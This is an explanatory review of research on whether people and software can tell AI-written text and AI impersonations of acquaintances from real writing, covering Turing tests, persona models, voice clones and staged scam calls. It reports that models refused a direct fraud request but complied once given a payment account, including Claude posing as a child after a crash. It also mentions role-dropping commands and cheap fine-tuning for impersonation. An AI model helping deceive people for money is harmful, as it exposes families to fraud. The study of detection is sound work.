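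The researchers noticed one outstanding reader in a first group of five and then recruited four others with similar experience, so the final sample of five was small and not random. But all four recruits also did well, which would be unlikely if the first reader had just been lucky.

The frequent users mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of their explanations. They looked for words that language models overuse, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, especially "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three things. They also noticed when every expert in an article spoke in the same polished way, and when the ending was vaguely optimistic. Human journalists tend to repeat "says", whereas the models varied it with "notes" and "explains". One reader also paid attention to names. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles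 and 70% of those by Claude.

The less experienced readers also looked at vocabulary, grammar and tone, but misread them. They treated any fancy word and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and thought that people wrote more correctly than models do. Someone who edits chatbot drafts for a living has probably seen thousands of examples whose source they knew. A short course helps much less than that experience. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) surveys earlier research and reports that training raised people's accuracy on text by GPT-3, an older model, only to about 55%.

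The frequent users still caught about 95% of the AI articles after they were paraphrased. AI vocabulary came up in 88% of their correct explanations, up from 70% before paraphrasing. Perhaps the rewording introduced more of the words the model tends to use.

Russell and colleagues then collected the readers' own clues in a guidebook and told a newer model, o1-pro, to write articles that avoided them. Four of the five readers still caught at least 87% of these articles. The fifth caught none, despite having caught at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude. This reader had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used many of both. Human writers can also use the supposed AI words, and when the frequent users mistook human writing for AI writing, they often pointed to words such as "delve" or "crucial".

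These results are hard to apply to a family's messages. A text that asks for money may have 15 words and none of the quotations, conclusions or lists of three that an article of several hundred words has room for.

### Readers who were not looking for AI

Most people perform more like Russell's first group. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants gave almost identical average ratings to news written by people and by six language models. Those who said they knew a lot about fake news did somewhat better. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items but declined after about 30, and tired readers increasingly answered "fake". Teachers don't seem to do much better. In one experiment in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones.

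Unlike those lecturers and news readers, people who open an ordinary message don't have to look for a difference, so Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what people assume when nobody mentions AI. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email, such as an apology, and to rate its sender. They told one group that the sender had written the email, another that AI had generated it, and a third that either was possible. They told a fourth group nothing about the source.

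People who knew that AI had generated the email thought much less of the sender. Zhu and Molnar used this difference to work out how suspicious the other groups were. A reader who is unsure about the source should give a rating between the two known cases:

rating when unsure = (chance of human × rating if human) + (chance of AI × rating if AI)

If readers give a sender 6 points for writing an email and 4 for having AI write it, a reader who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI wrote it should give 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2. In the experiment, readers who were told nothing about who wrote the email gave nearly the same ratings as readers who knew a person had written it, as if the chance of AI were zero. Even readers who knew that AI was possible gave higher ratings than this calculation justifies. Yet 46% of the participants said they had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

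A second experiment brought the total to more than 1,300 people. Molnar reports in his summary for The Conversation that frequent AI users were no more sceptical than other people when the source wasn't mentioned. Russell's readers had been paid to look for AI, which may explain the different results. Someone who is excellent at spotting a chatbot's phrasing could still not think to look for it in a message from a friend.

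The evidence about suspicion is indirect because it comes from ratings of a sender's character. The senders were also imaginary, and none was a relative with a long history of messages to compare. People might be more suspicious of a request for money than of an apology.

### A polished message from a sister

Suppose Tom's sister Nina texts in fragments, such as "home by 6 u cooking". One evening he gets this message from her account: "Hi Tom, I hope you're having a lovely evening. I've run into an unexpected problem with my bank, and I'd be so grateful if you could lend me £300."

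Tom can look for words typical of a model by comparing this message with how people generally write, and it sounds a little like a chatbot. He can also look for words unusual for Nina by comparing it with her earlier texts, and nearly everything about it is odd, from the greeting to the apostrophes.

Whether a message sounds like a chatbot and whether it sounds like its supposed sender can have different answers. If Nina were a solicitor who always texted in full sentences, the same message could sound like a chatbot and also exactly like her. "hey hun lend us 300 x" sounds nothing like a chatbot, but if Nina has never called anyone "hun", somebody else may have typed it, and only a comparison with her usual texts can catch a human impostor.

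Tom needs a likelihood ratio to judge how much each comparison should worry him. This is the probability of the observation if the sender is genuine, divided by its probability if the sender is an impostor. A ratio below 1 suggests an impostor. Suppose hypothetically that chatbot polish appears in 20% of honest requests for help and 60% of fraudulent ones. The ratio is 20/60, or one third, so the polish triples the odds of an impostor. If those odds were 1 to 1,000 before, they rise to only 3 to 1,000.

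Suppose Tom knows that only one in 200 of Nina's own requests has looked like this. The ratio becomes 0.5/60, or 1/120, and the odds of an impostor rise 120-fold. The break with her idiolect is much stronger evidence than the chatbot phrasing because Tom is now comparing the request with Nina's own writing, and she almost never writes this way.

But the evidence weakens if Nina starts using a chatbot for awkward messages. If one in five of her requests comes out polished, the ratio goes back to one third. Zhu and Molnar's 46% suggests that many people already have a relative who does this. A text that looks just like hers is reassuring only if an impostor is unlikely to have her old messages to copy.

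Software can also make this kind of comparison. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) used 600 human-written passages of 500 words each, and paired each passage with two continuations, one by the passage's author and one by GPT-4o. A program that chose the continuation closer in style to the passage picked the human one 82% of the time. GPT-4o, shown the same passage and asked which continuation was human, was right 68% of the time.

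The gap varied a lot with the type of writing. On podcast transcripts, the style comparison was right every time, while GPT-4o was right only 33% of the time. On academic prose, the style comparison was barely better than guessing, at 55%, while GPT-4o reached 73%. The style comparison probably did worse on academic prose because academics write to a common standard that hides their habits. Its podcast result may owe more to the difference between speech and tidy prose than to any one speaker's idiolect. A sample of earlier writing is most useful when the person writes in a distinctive way, as Nina does.

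### Politicians on paper

In experiments with public figures, readers know whose words they are supposed to be reading, so their task is closer to judging identity. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, used 32 short speeches attributed to Joe Biden or Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. They showed each speech as a transcript, an audio clip or a video, and asked participants whether it was real.

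| Form of the speech | Accuracy of 501 recruited participants | Accuracy of 41,313 online visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% |

So people relied mostly on how the politicians spoke, and the words alone helped them little. Half the speeches were fabricated, so a score of 43% means the online visitors called real transcripts fake about 14 percentage points more often than fabricated ones. There were too many visitors for this to be chance. Some of the fabricated speeches must have sounded more like the presidents than some of the real ones did.

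The advantage of sound over words has probably shrunk since then. In another of their experiments, participants caught 83% of fake videos that used a voice actor but only 72% of those that used synthetic speech based on the presidents' own voices. The newer clones in Lavan's listening tests were even harder to detect.

In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) took 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures had given on the BBC programme *Question Time*, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the same questions while impersonating them. A representative group of 948 British adults then rated how likely it was that the named person had really given each answer. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that AI had written some of the answers.

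The readers rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. On a scale from 0 (no consistent preference) to 1 (the same preference every time), this preference was 0.55 when people saw one answer at a time and 0.28 when they saw the real and imitated answers side by side. Readers paid some attention to who was supposed to be speaking, since they gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong person. Readers who said they knew the speaker showed the same pattern as everyone else, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

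The imitations hardly ever used phrases such as "I think", contained more abstract nouns and repeated more of the question than the real speakers' answers did. These differences in style didn't lower their ratings. Differences in content didn't reveal the imitations either. Readers who saw both answers thought the content differed in about half of the pairs. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of those pairs and found that the imitation took a different position from the real speaker in 13.

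One reason the imitations could sound more authentic than the real people is that the real answers were transcripts of live speech, which looks untidy on paper. Herbold admits in 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* that the setting was "a bit unfair" to the speakers on coherence. Another possible reason is that the model had little information about each speaker. The article says that the chatbot was trained on the programme, but the researchers' instructions gave it only the question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia entry. Without a sample of how the person talks, it must have written roughly what people expect from, say, a Conservative minister. Most readers probably had only the same general expectations to judge the answer by. Tom can compare a message with years of texts from Nina, as well as with his general idea of how sisters write.

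### Differences that survive imitation

An impostor who does have writing samples can get closer, but a computer can still often detect the imitation. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025), nine freely available language models wrote one-sentence replies imitating social media users. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to separate these replies from real ones. It was right at least 85% of the time when a model had only a description of the user. Better methods of imitation lowered its accuracy to between 70% and 80%.

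Showing the models examples of a user's replies helped a little. Fine-tuning, which should in theory give the closest copy, did not make the replies more realistic and sometimes made them easier to detect. The most persistent differences were emotional. Toxicity scores (which measure rude or abusive language) were among the best clues for nearly every model, and the replies also differed in how they expressed affection and optimism. When the researchers generated 20 replies and chose the one hardest to detect, its meaning tended to be further from what the real user had said, so an impostor may have to choose between a convincing style and an accurate meaning.

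Most of these models were small, and a criminal could use a much better one. The classifier was also trained on many replies, so it could detect slight differences in averages that no reader would notice in a single message.

Software, at least, can still detect AI style in text from newer models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models one document at a time and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. Partly AI-written texts were harder to recognise. In a smaller sample, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, recognised AI prose 81% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas. Honest senders also supply the ideas when they ask a chatbot to tidy a message.

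Fable 5.2 could also name the company behind almost every text by a model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. In their explanations, it and two other models described OpenAI's texts as hedged, with frequent aphorisms, Anthropic's as dryly witty, with quiet endings, and Google's as having too many adjectives and clichés. These differences help explain why one of Russell's experts, who had never used Claude, did worse on its articles, since a reader who knows the words one chatbot tends to use may miss another's. The models that wrote the texts were following ordinary briefs for stories and articles, so the results don't show how much of the style remains when a model imitates a particular person.

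Desai and colleagues also asked the models to name human authors without giving them a list of candidates or writing samples. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 conference, whose text and authorship had never been public. It identified the username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% when the user had posted more than 500 times in the past year. A single text can therefore reveal a lot about who wrote it, partly through its subject matter. Paraphrasing a text with AI only partly hid the author, because clues in the content remained.

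Success depended on how familiar the writer was to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but under 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. So a chatbot would be unlikely to recognise a text from Nina if she has published nothing online. Tom has read far more of her writing than any model has, but none of these experiments tested whether people can use such familiarity. Other researchers have therefore had people chat with an imitation of someone they know.

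## Conversation experiments in which acquaintances judge an imitation

Most experiments with acquaintances use live text chats, so participants can ask questions and judge the answers, as they could if they received an odd message from a friend's account.

### Three minutes with a friend or a copy

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) used the private messages of 12 people to build language models that imitated them. They recruited 114 people who knew one of the 12, from slight acquaintances to close family. Each participant chatted by text for three minutes, either with the person they knew or with a model posing as that person, and then judged which it was. The participants knew what the experiment was about, and they learned the right answer after every chat. The software delayed the models' replies to match the real person's typing speed, so that fast replies wouldn't reveal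 the model.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked from instructions and one sample chat of 15 to 38 messages. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, on an average of about 13,000 of each person's replies, or on smaller sets. Most versions had a "memory", software that condensed years of messages into short, dated facts and gave the model up to seven relevant ones during the chat.

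Besides pass rates, the table gives average scores on a scale from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human).

| Who was chatting | Pass rate | Score on general topics | Score on personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 70.53% | 4.39 | 5.05 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all replies, with memory | 44.44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all replies, no memory | 42.11% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
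| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 replies, with memory | 25.43% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions only, with memory | 25.00% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| o1, instructions only, with memory | 12.50% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only, with memory | 5.41% | 2.33 | 1.82 |

Participants rejected the real person in nearly 30% of chats, so a perfect copy would pass about 70% of the time. The best model passed 44% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.7, roughly what Barrington's listeners achieved in telling cloned voices from real ones. The d′ is about 1.2 for Claude and about 2.1 for GPT-4o. Acquaintances therefore detected all of these imitations better than chance, but they often misjudged the best one.

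People often failed to recognise their own friends, and judges make similar mistakes with strangers in Turing tests, where they chat with an unseen person or machine and decide which it is. Judges identified real people as human only 66% of the time in Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and 67% in their *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). *Human misidentification in Turing tests* describes judges at Bletchley Park in 2012 also mistaking people for machines, which researchers call the confederate effect. People who expect machines start to mistake humans for them, much as Lavan's listeners doubted real voices after hearing good clones. Knowing the person seems to have helped Shi's judges very little, though three minutes on whether pineapple belongs on pizza gave the chatters little chance to be themselves.

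### Personal topics and texting habits

Half of the table's comparison depends on the topic. The researchers wrote 120 topics and gave participants one at random for each chat. General topics, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, need almost no personal knowledge, so the score depends mainly on style. Personal topics, such as a favourite trip with friends, also require facts about the person's life.

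Both real people and the best model were more convincing on personal topics than on general ones. The model's advantage on personal topics seems to have come from its memory, since the same model without memory scored about 3.5 on both kinds. Memory may also have made it less convincing on general topics, because small models sometimes inserted a remembered fact into a chat where it didn't belong. These differences are uncertain, and overall, memory raised the pass rate by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

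A model can do well on personal topics because an open invitation to talk about a holiday lets it choose any real trip in the message archive. The same freedom helps a fraudster, who can pick a detail that sounds like proof of identity. Shi and colleagues found that many models refused a direct request to deceive someone for money, but asked for help once they were given an account name on the payment app Venmo. In one example, Claude posed as a son or daughter who had been in a crash and apologised to "mom" about the car that both parents had helped to buy the year before.

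The models that worked from instructions failed mainly on tone. Claude copied abbreviations and emojis quite well, but one participant rejected it because it showed "way too much enthusiasm" to be the person it was imitating. GPT-4o and o1 sounded too polished. The fine-tuned models came closer to the person's tone but were more likely to change the subject or their opinion abruptly. Fine-tuning on just 500 replies was enough to match Claude's pass rate, and Shi and colleagues report a computing cost of under $5 for their method.

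Participants were more accurate when they often texted the person being imitated, but closeness to that person did not predict accuracy. Even friends and siblings struggled if they seldom texted each other. This makes sense, because people can know someone well from spending time or talking together without learning how that person punctuates or whether they write "ok" or "okay".

Experience with AI was the only other personal characteristic that predicted accuracy. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the models would fool a broader group more often. That is plausible but uncertain, because in later Turing tests, accuracy was not consistently linked to how much people knew about language models.

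### Asking about the halftime show

Shi and colleagues told participants to chat naturally but did not stop them from trying to expose the AI. Some used contextual probing, which in a chat about a party to watch American football could mean asking about the recent Super Bowl halftime show. Others asked where the person was or what conditions were like there. Shi and colleagues report that participants who asked such questions consistently identified the AI.

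The questions worked because the models lacked current information. A language model learns about public events from training data that stops at some date, and these models could not look up anything later. Their memory could supply a fact from last December, but it held nothing about the day of the conversation, such as where the real person was that afternoon.

Asking "Are you AI?" did not work. The instructions gave the model the person's name and described it as a human, not an AI, so it denied being an AI. A human impostor could truthfully give the same answer. Some participants tried commands designed to make a chatbot drop its role. These were generally less effective, and Shi and colleagues suggest that participants relied on outdated tricks.

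Contextual probing looks promising, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the pass rates. Shi and colleagues don't report how many participants tried it or how often real people failed the same questions. Someone who left the party before halftime couldn't describe the halftime show either, so a judge who treats every failure to answer as proof of a machine will reject some real friends.

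To detect an imitation, a participant also has to act on a wrong answer. In one chat, a fine-tuned model with no memory gave a 4K camera as its first expensive purchase. The participant replied, "I had no idea you did that", and asked about photography. The model's next reply was that it used to take pictures, mainly of friends, but no longer did. The participant mentioned afterwards that they couldn't remember the friend ever being interested in photography, but still rated the chat 6 out of 7 for being human. The style matched the friend's, and it was plausible that the friend had an old hobby the participant had never heard about.

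### Two chatters who both claim to be the same friend

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested impersonation with a game called the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator joins a chat room with two people identified only as X and Y. One is the target, whom the interrogator knows, and the other is an impersonator trying to pass for the target. After at most ten minutes, the interrogator has to say which is the target. Random guessing would be right half the time.

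The researchers began with humans only. Ten groups of three students who knew one another well played 30 rounds in total, taking turns in each role. The chats were about how to bring a baby elephant down from a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or deal with a bomb in a museum. Each round had a $10 prize, which went to the impersonator if the interrogator was wrong. Interrogators chose correctly in 17 of the 30, or 57%.

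Afterwards, participants explained how they had tried to recognise one another, and the researchers sorted their answers into 12 signals.

| Type of signal | Signals that participants named |
|---|---|
| Writing style | Word choice; sentence structure; typos, spellings and emojis; speed of reply |
| Personality | Openness; conscientiousness; extraversion; agreeableness; neuroticism |
| Biography | Age, gender and background; personal history; values and preferences |

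Most groups relied on just four of these signals: word choice, small habits such as typos and emojis, conscientiousness and extraversion. A conscientious friend, for instance, might start organising the elephant's rescue. The researchers did not check which signals led to correct answers.

Close friendship seemed both to help and to hinder detection. The closest group got all three of its rounds wrong, while the next two closest groups got all three right. A close friend knows what to look for as a judge and what to copy as an impersonator. With only three rounds per group, this pattern could be chance.

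In every AI round, the system imitated the same man, the paper's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. For each reply, software searched an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024 and gave the model the 50 most relevant passages. The model also received his personality test results, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography.

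Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for two to 13 years, played in pairs. The researchers did not tell them that AI was involved. In ten rounds, the system took the author's place and competed with a friend who was trying to imitate him, and the interrogators chose the system in seven. In 20 other rounds, the author competed with the system, and the interrogators chose him in 13.

Judging by these numbers, the AI seems better than the author's friends at imitating him, but less convincing than the author himself. The samples are too small to establish either point.

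| The interrogator's choice | Result | Plausible range for the true rate (95% interval) | Chance that coin tosses would be at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person or human impersonator | Real person in 17 of 30 | 39% to 73% | 58% |
| AI or friend, both imitating the author | AI in 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | 34% |
| Author or AI | Author in 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% | 26% |

The last column shows how often guessing alone would produce such a result. Ten coin tosses split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so such a split is weak evidence that a coin is biased. The usual standard is a chance below 5%. To meet it, the interrogators would have needed 21 correct answers out of 30 in the human rounds, the AI would have had to win nine of its ten rounds against friends, and the author would have had to win 15 of his 20 against the AI.

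The friends may still have some ability to tell the AI from the author. If they could pick him out 65% of the time, an experiment with 20 rounds would reach statistical significance at the 5% level only about one time in four. The result is compatible both with friends who can't tell the two apart and with friends who recognise him four times out of five.

The ban on personal questions matters at least as much as the sample size. Wellyanto and colleagues gave every round a topic partly because questions such as what the interrogator had given the target for a birthday would have made the game too easy. In the human rounds, anyone who tried to get round the rules with unrelated personal questions lost the prize for that round. Interrogators therefore couldn't use the method that worked best in IMPersona and had to rely on style, personality and whatever facts came up. The 57% for human impersonators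 reflects how hard it is to recognise a friend when the conversation is limited to a set topic, such as elephants. A mother who gets a strange text from her son can ask him anything, so she should do better if she thinks to ask a personal question.

Shared history helped even under these rules. One interrogator recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but did not notice the clue. In another round, the AI brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian monument in a New York museum, and the interrogator wondered whether the author had ever been to New York. The researchers found that the AI seldom invented facts but also rarely used the biographical details it had.

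Most complaints about the AI were that it exaggerated the author's habits. It used the author's favourite emojis too often and opened three messages with "Yo bruh" in the same format. It also wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a chat, though the author usually saves it for the end. One interrogator called it incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't argue back. A list of someone's habits apparently doesn't give a model enough information about how often or when they occur.

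At the end of the session, the researchers asked whether any of the players might have been an AI, and only six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. Some people therefore correctly rejected the AI's claimed identity without questioning whether it was human, presumably because they took it for a friend doing a poor impression.

Other features of the design make the AI results hard to interpret. In the rounds against the AI, the author may have been less convincing because he had to keep up two chats at once, while a separate copy of the AI handled each one. On the other hand, the friends had already seen the AI's writing in an earlier round, and half of them had practised imitating the author. All of the friends were men, and the author designed the system and recruited the judges from his own circle.

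### Friends and strangers ranking the same replies

Neither of these experiments included strangers, so they can't show whether friends are better judges. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared friends and strangers directly. A volunteer gave them about ten years of private messages, and they built five imitations with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Two looked up old messages or stored memories, one was fine-tuned on the volunteer's chats, and two combined fine-tuning with one of the look-up methods.

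The researchers put 60 questions to the volunteer and to each imitation. Half were everyday chat, such as what news the person had seen lately, and half asked about lasting opinions and preferences. Judges saw all six replies to each question in random order and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and background. Immediate relatives did not take part.

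The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers preferred the replies of a model that had stored memories but no fine-tuning, and ranked them above the real person's significantly more often than chance. The friends ranked imitations like this one, which used only old messages or memories, below every fine-tuned version.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower pace of small ones. The real answer was "Big cities", followed by a short reason. The answer from the model with memories but no fine-tuning leaned towards big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. Such a balanced answer would sound reasonable from anybody, and judges ranked it last on average.

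Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where the replies had to be short and casual in the right way. Looking up old messages helped most with opinions, where the model had to match what the volunteer had said before. The friends found models that did both more convincing than models that did only one. IMPersona reports a similar pattern, with memory helping on personal topics and fine-tuning helping with style.

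More history also helped the strongest type of imitation. The researchers used software to compare its replies with the volunteer's, and the match improved as they added older messages, up to about eight years' worth. Going back further made the match slightly worse, probably because people's habits change, so a criminal who steals a mailbox doesn't need the owner's entire message history.

This is the clearest evidence that knowing somebody helps a reader spot an imitation of their writing, but it comes from one volunteer and 12 judges, and the statistical tests treat each judge's many rankings as independent. The judges also had an easier task than Tom has with a message from his sister Nina, because they could always compare the imitation with the real reply, though they couldn't ask a follow-up question.

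### Live questions and finished transcripts

None of the experiments with acquaintances compared people who could ask questions with people who only read the answers, but researchers have done so with strangers. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) took 500 transcripts from Jones and Bergen's 2023 Turing test and showed each of 109 students a random 50. The students had to decide whether a human or an AI had answered the questions. They were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the people who had asked the questions.

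| Who was answering | Pass rate with live questioners | Pass rate with transcript readers |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of GPT-4 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Real people | not stated for this sample; 66% in the full experiment | 58.2% |

The readers mistook the best version of GPT-4 for a human more often than they correctly identified real people. They saw the same words as the live questioners, but they could not choose the next question or notice how long each reply took. If the questioner had not asked about something a reader found suspicious, the reader had to guess.

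Live questioning probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 16 percentage points. The live questioners had volunteered through social media, while the readers were students working through 50 transcripts for course credit, which could have made them careless. But carelessness should have made them worse at recognising every kind of participant. Rathi and colleagues found that the readers did worse than the live questioners on the modern models, but about as well on real people and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

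Readers were less accurate on longer transcripts, probably because live questioners could stop early once they felt sure, so the short transcripts tended to contain an obvious giveaway. An impersonator may still be behind a long conversation that has raised no suspicion.

People who can ask questions often choose ones that don't help them detect an imitation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then picked which one was human. When GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, judges chose it over the real human 73% of the time. Without that character, they chose it 36% of the time. The low pass rates Shi found for models given instructions may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the models.

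Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in about half. They were most accurate in the few games where they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective.

That result seems to contradict IMPersona, where asking about local conditions exposed the models, but Shi's participants knew the person being imitated. When a stranger says it is raining, the judge can't tell whether it is, so the question is only small talk. If Tom knows that Nina is in Lisbon, he can check her answer, which makes the same question a form of contextual probing.

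Some of Jones and Bergen's most accurate judges picked a witness as human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. But when judges are deciding whether they are talking to a particular acquaintance, gaps in the witness's knowledge of that person's life suggest an imitation. A model imitating a particular person therefore has to hide most of what it knows about the world and also produce personal details that it may never have had.

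Shared experience may help even strangers tell a human from an AI, though fellow students have far less of it to draw on than friends do. Judges who were students at the University of California San Diego picked the human over GPT-4.5 in 31% of games, compared with 24% for judges recruited online, and over Llama 3.1 405B in 55%, compared with 35%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students could ask one another about campus life. The researchers had told the models which psychology courses were running that term, so the models had some of this common ground too.

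### When another person takes over the chat

British police sometimes take over the online chat account of an arrested offender, or of a child an offender has been targeting, once the child is safe. An officer then has to continue the conversation without arousing suspicion. Grant and MacLeod (2016), in *Assuming Identities Online*, designed an experiment to find out what the officer needs to copy.

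Twelve undergraduates, 12 postgraduates in forensic linguistics and 12 police trainees took part in groups of three. In each group, a judge chatted with a partner on Yahoo! Messenger for 15 minutes. At some point, the third member took over the partner's keyboard and tried to continue in the same style. The judge knew this would happen and had to say when it had. Everyone was human, so the judges only had to decide whether the person typing had changed.

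The impersonators' preparation varied across three sessions. In one, they had no preparation and sat with their backs to the screen until their turn. In another, they watched the partner type first. In the last, they had about a week to study transcripts of the partner's earlier chats and could keep their notes beside them. Those who fooled the judge entered a prize draw.

Impersonators without linguistics training mostly copied surface features such as spelling, capital letters, abbreviations and punctuation. The postgraduates also paid attention to how the partner changed the subject, took turns and made requests. Judges noticed surface mistakes first, but they also noticed mistakes in these conversational habits. In the undergraduate group, 69% of the judgements mentioned timing or message length.

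The article is mainly about the method and doesn't report how often judges found the switch, or whether those who relied on timing were right more often. But it does suggest that a sudden change in rhythm may stand out when an impostor hijacks an account in the middle of a conversation, because the earlier messages show how the real person was writing a few minutes before.

Software can imitate a person's timing fairly easily. Shi's models copied each person's typing speed. In the Personal Imitation Game, the AI took about 25 seconds to reply, close to the human median of 26, and none of the friends who suspected a machine gave timing as a reason.

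*Disguise and imitation of language style in WhatsApp messages*, by De Boer, Blackwell and van der Houwen, found that human impostors can also make major changes to their style. In the study, 120 Dutch students wrote messages in their normal style, then tried to disguise it and to imitate another style.

### Newer models with a search engine

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of December 2026. Every model that imitated a particular person dates from 2024, including those in the two papers published this year. Google no longer supports the version of Gemini that Wellyanto and colleagues used. The fine-tuned models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters, because the researchers needed to train them cheaply on private messages. Nobody fine-tuned a large or current model, so 44% may not be the most that an impersonator can achieve.

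The advice to ask about current events has become especially unreliable, because a search tool can supply much of the up-to-date information a model lacks. Shi and colleagues expected this lack to remain a weakness even as models' style improved, but it was a limit of the systems they built. When somebody asks about last night's halftime show, the model writes a search query, and software adds the results to the conversation before the model replies. This can take a few seconds, no longer than many people take to answer a text.

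A model doesn't always need a search tool to answer questions about recent events. Jones and Bergen put recent news stories into their models' instructions. Human impostors with a phone have always been able to look up who won a recent match.

Questions about the weather have the same problem if the impostor knows which town the person is supposed to be in. A question about a public event may still be useful if the real friend probably wouldn't know the answer. If Nina has never watched a football match, a confident account of the second half is more suspicious than "no idea, was it on?".

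The most useful questions for contextual probing are about things that two people said or did together and never wrote down. A search engine can't find what Nina spilled on Tom's sofa on Sunday, but an impostor who has her messages can if she sent Tom an apology on Monday. Software now makes message archives easier to collect and search. Wellyanto and colleagues had to write their own scripts to collect messages from six services, but they note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages.

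None of these experiments tested such questions against a model with live search and a full archive, and none tested people who had no reason to be suspicious.

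## Staged calls to people who were not warned

In most of the experiments so far, people knew that some of the voices or messages might be fake, but someone who answers a scam call gets no such warning. To find out what people do without a warning, researchers have to stage a deception and explain it afterwards.

### What an announcement changes

Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021), in *Hello, It's Me*, tested how mentioning fake speech affects people's judgements of cloned voices. In a survey, 200 Americans heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. One version of the survey never mentioned fake speech, and the other announced it in the title. The announcement made people more sceptical of the clones of nearly every unfamiliar speaker. Among famous voices, the effect was significant for Donald Trump but not for Michelle Obama.

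People who are looking for fakes also reject real voices. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements and compared them with results from 2021. Listeners caught 71% of fakes, down from 73%, but recognised only 64% of real voices, also down from 73%. These figures give a d′ (a measure of how well listeners tell real from fake) of about 0.9, down from 1.2, so listeners got somewhat worse at telling the two apart. They caught nearly as many fakes as before because they were more inclined to call any voice fake. Müller concludes instead that people are no worse at hearing the faults in synthetic speech and only trust real speech less.

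An announced test therefore overstates how vigilant people are. It prompts participants to consider whether the voice is fake, which a person on a real call has to think of alone. They can also answer "fake" without hurting someone they love, as a mother might if she said it to her real daughter.

For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) called the work phones of 3,000 Arizona State University staff without warning, arguing that asking for consent beforehand would have biased their results. They told the people who had gone along with the scam that it was an experiment.

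Ethics committees and employers limit what researchers can do in such experiments. Wenger's committee would not let her team ask for anything more personal than a student ID number. The university's personnel department refused to let Tu's calls use its name, so the researchers invented a "W-2 Administration", named after an American tax form. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* describes a fictitious agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, used in staged letters, emails and live calls to older adults. None of these researchers could take anyone's savings, so their results may not apply to requests for large sums.

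### An interviewer with a cold

In a second experiment, Wenger and colleagues interviewed 14 computer science students over Zoom, supposedly about privacy and voice assistants such as Siri. Two researchers ran each interview with their cameras off, which they said was to protect the student's privacy. One spoke normally, while the other used a tablet to play prepared clips in a clone of their own voice, made from less than five minutes of speech.

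The cloned voice asked each student how often they used voice assistants. Later it asked them to open a website, and finally to type their student ID number into the chat. All 14 students did everything it asked without visible hesitation.

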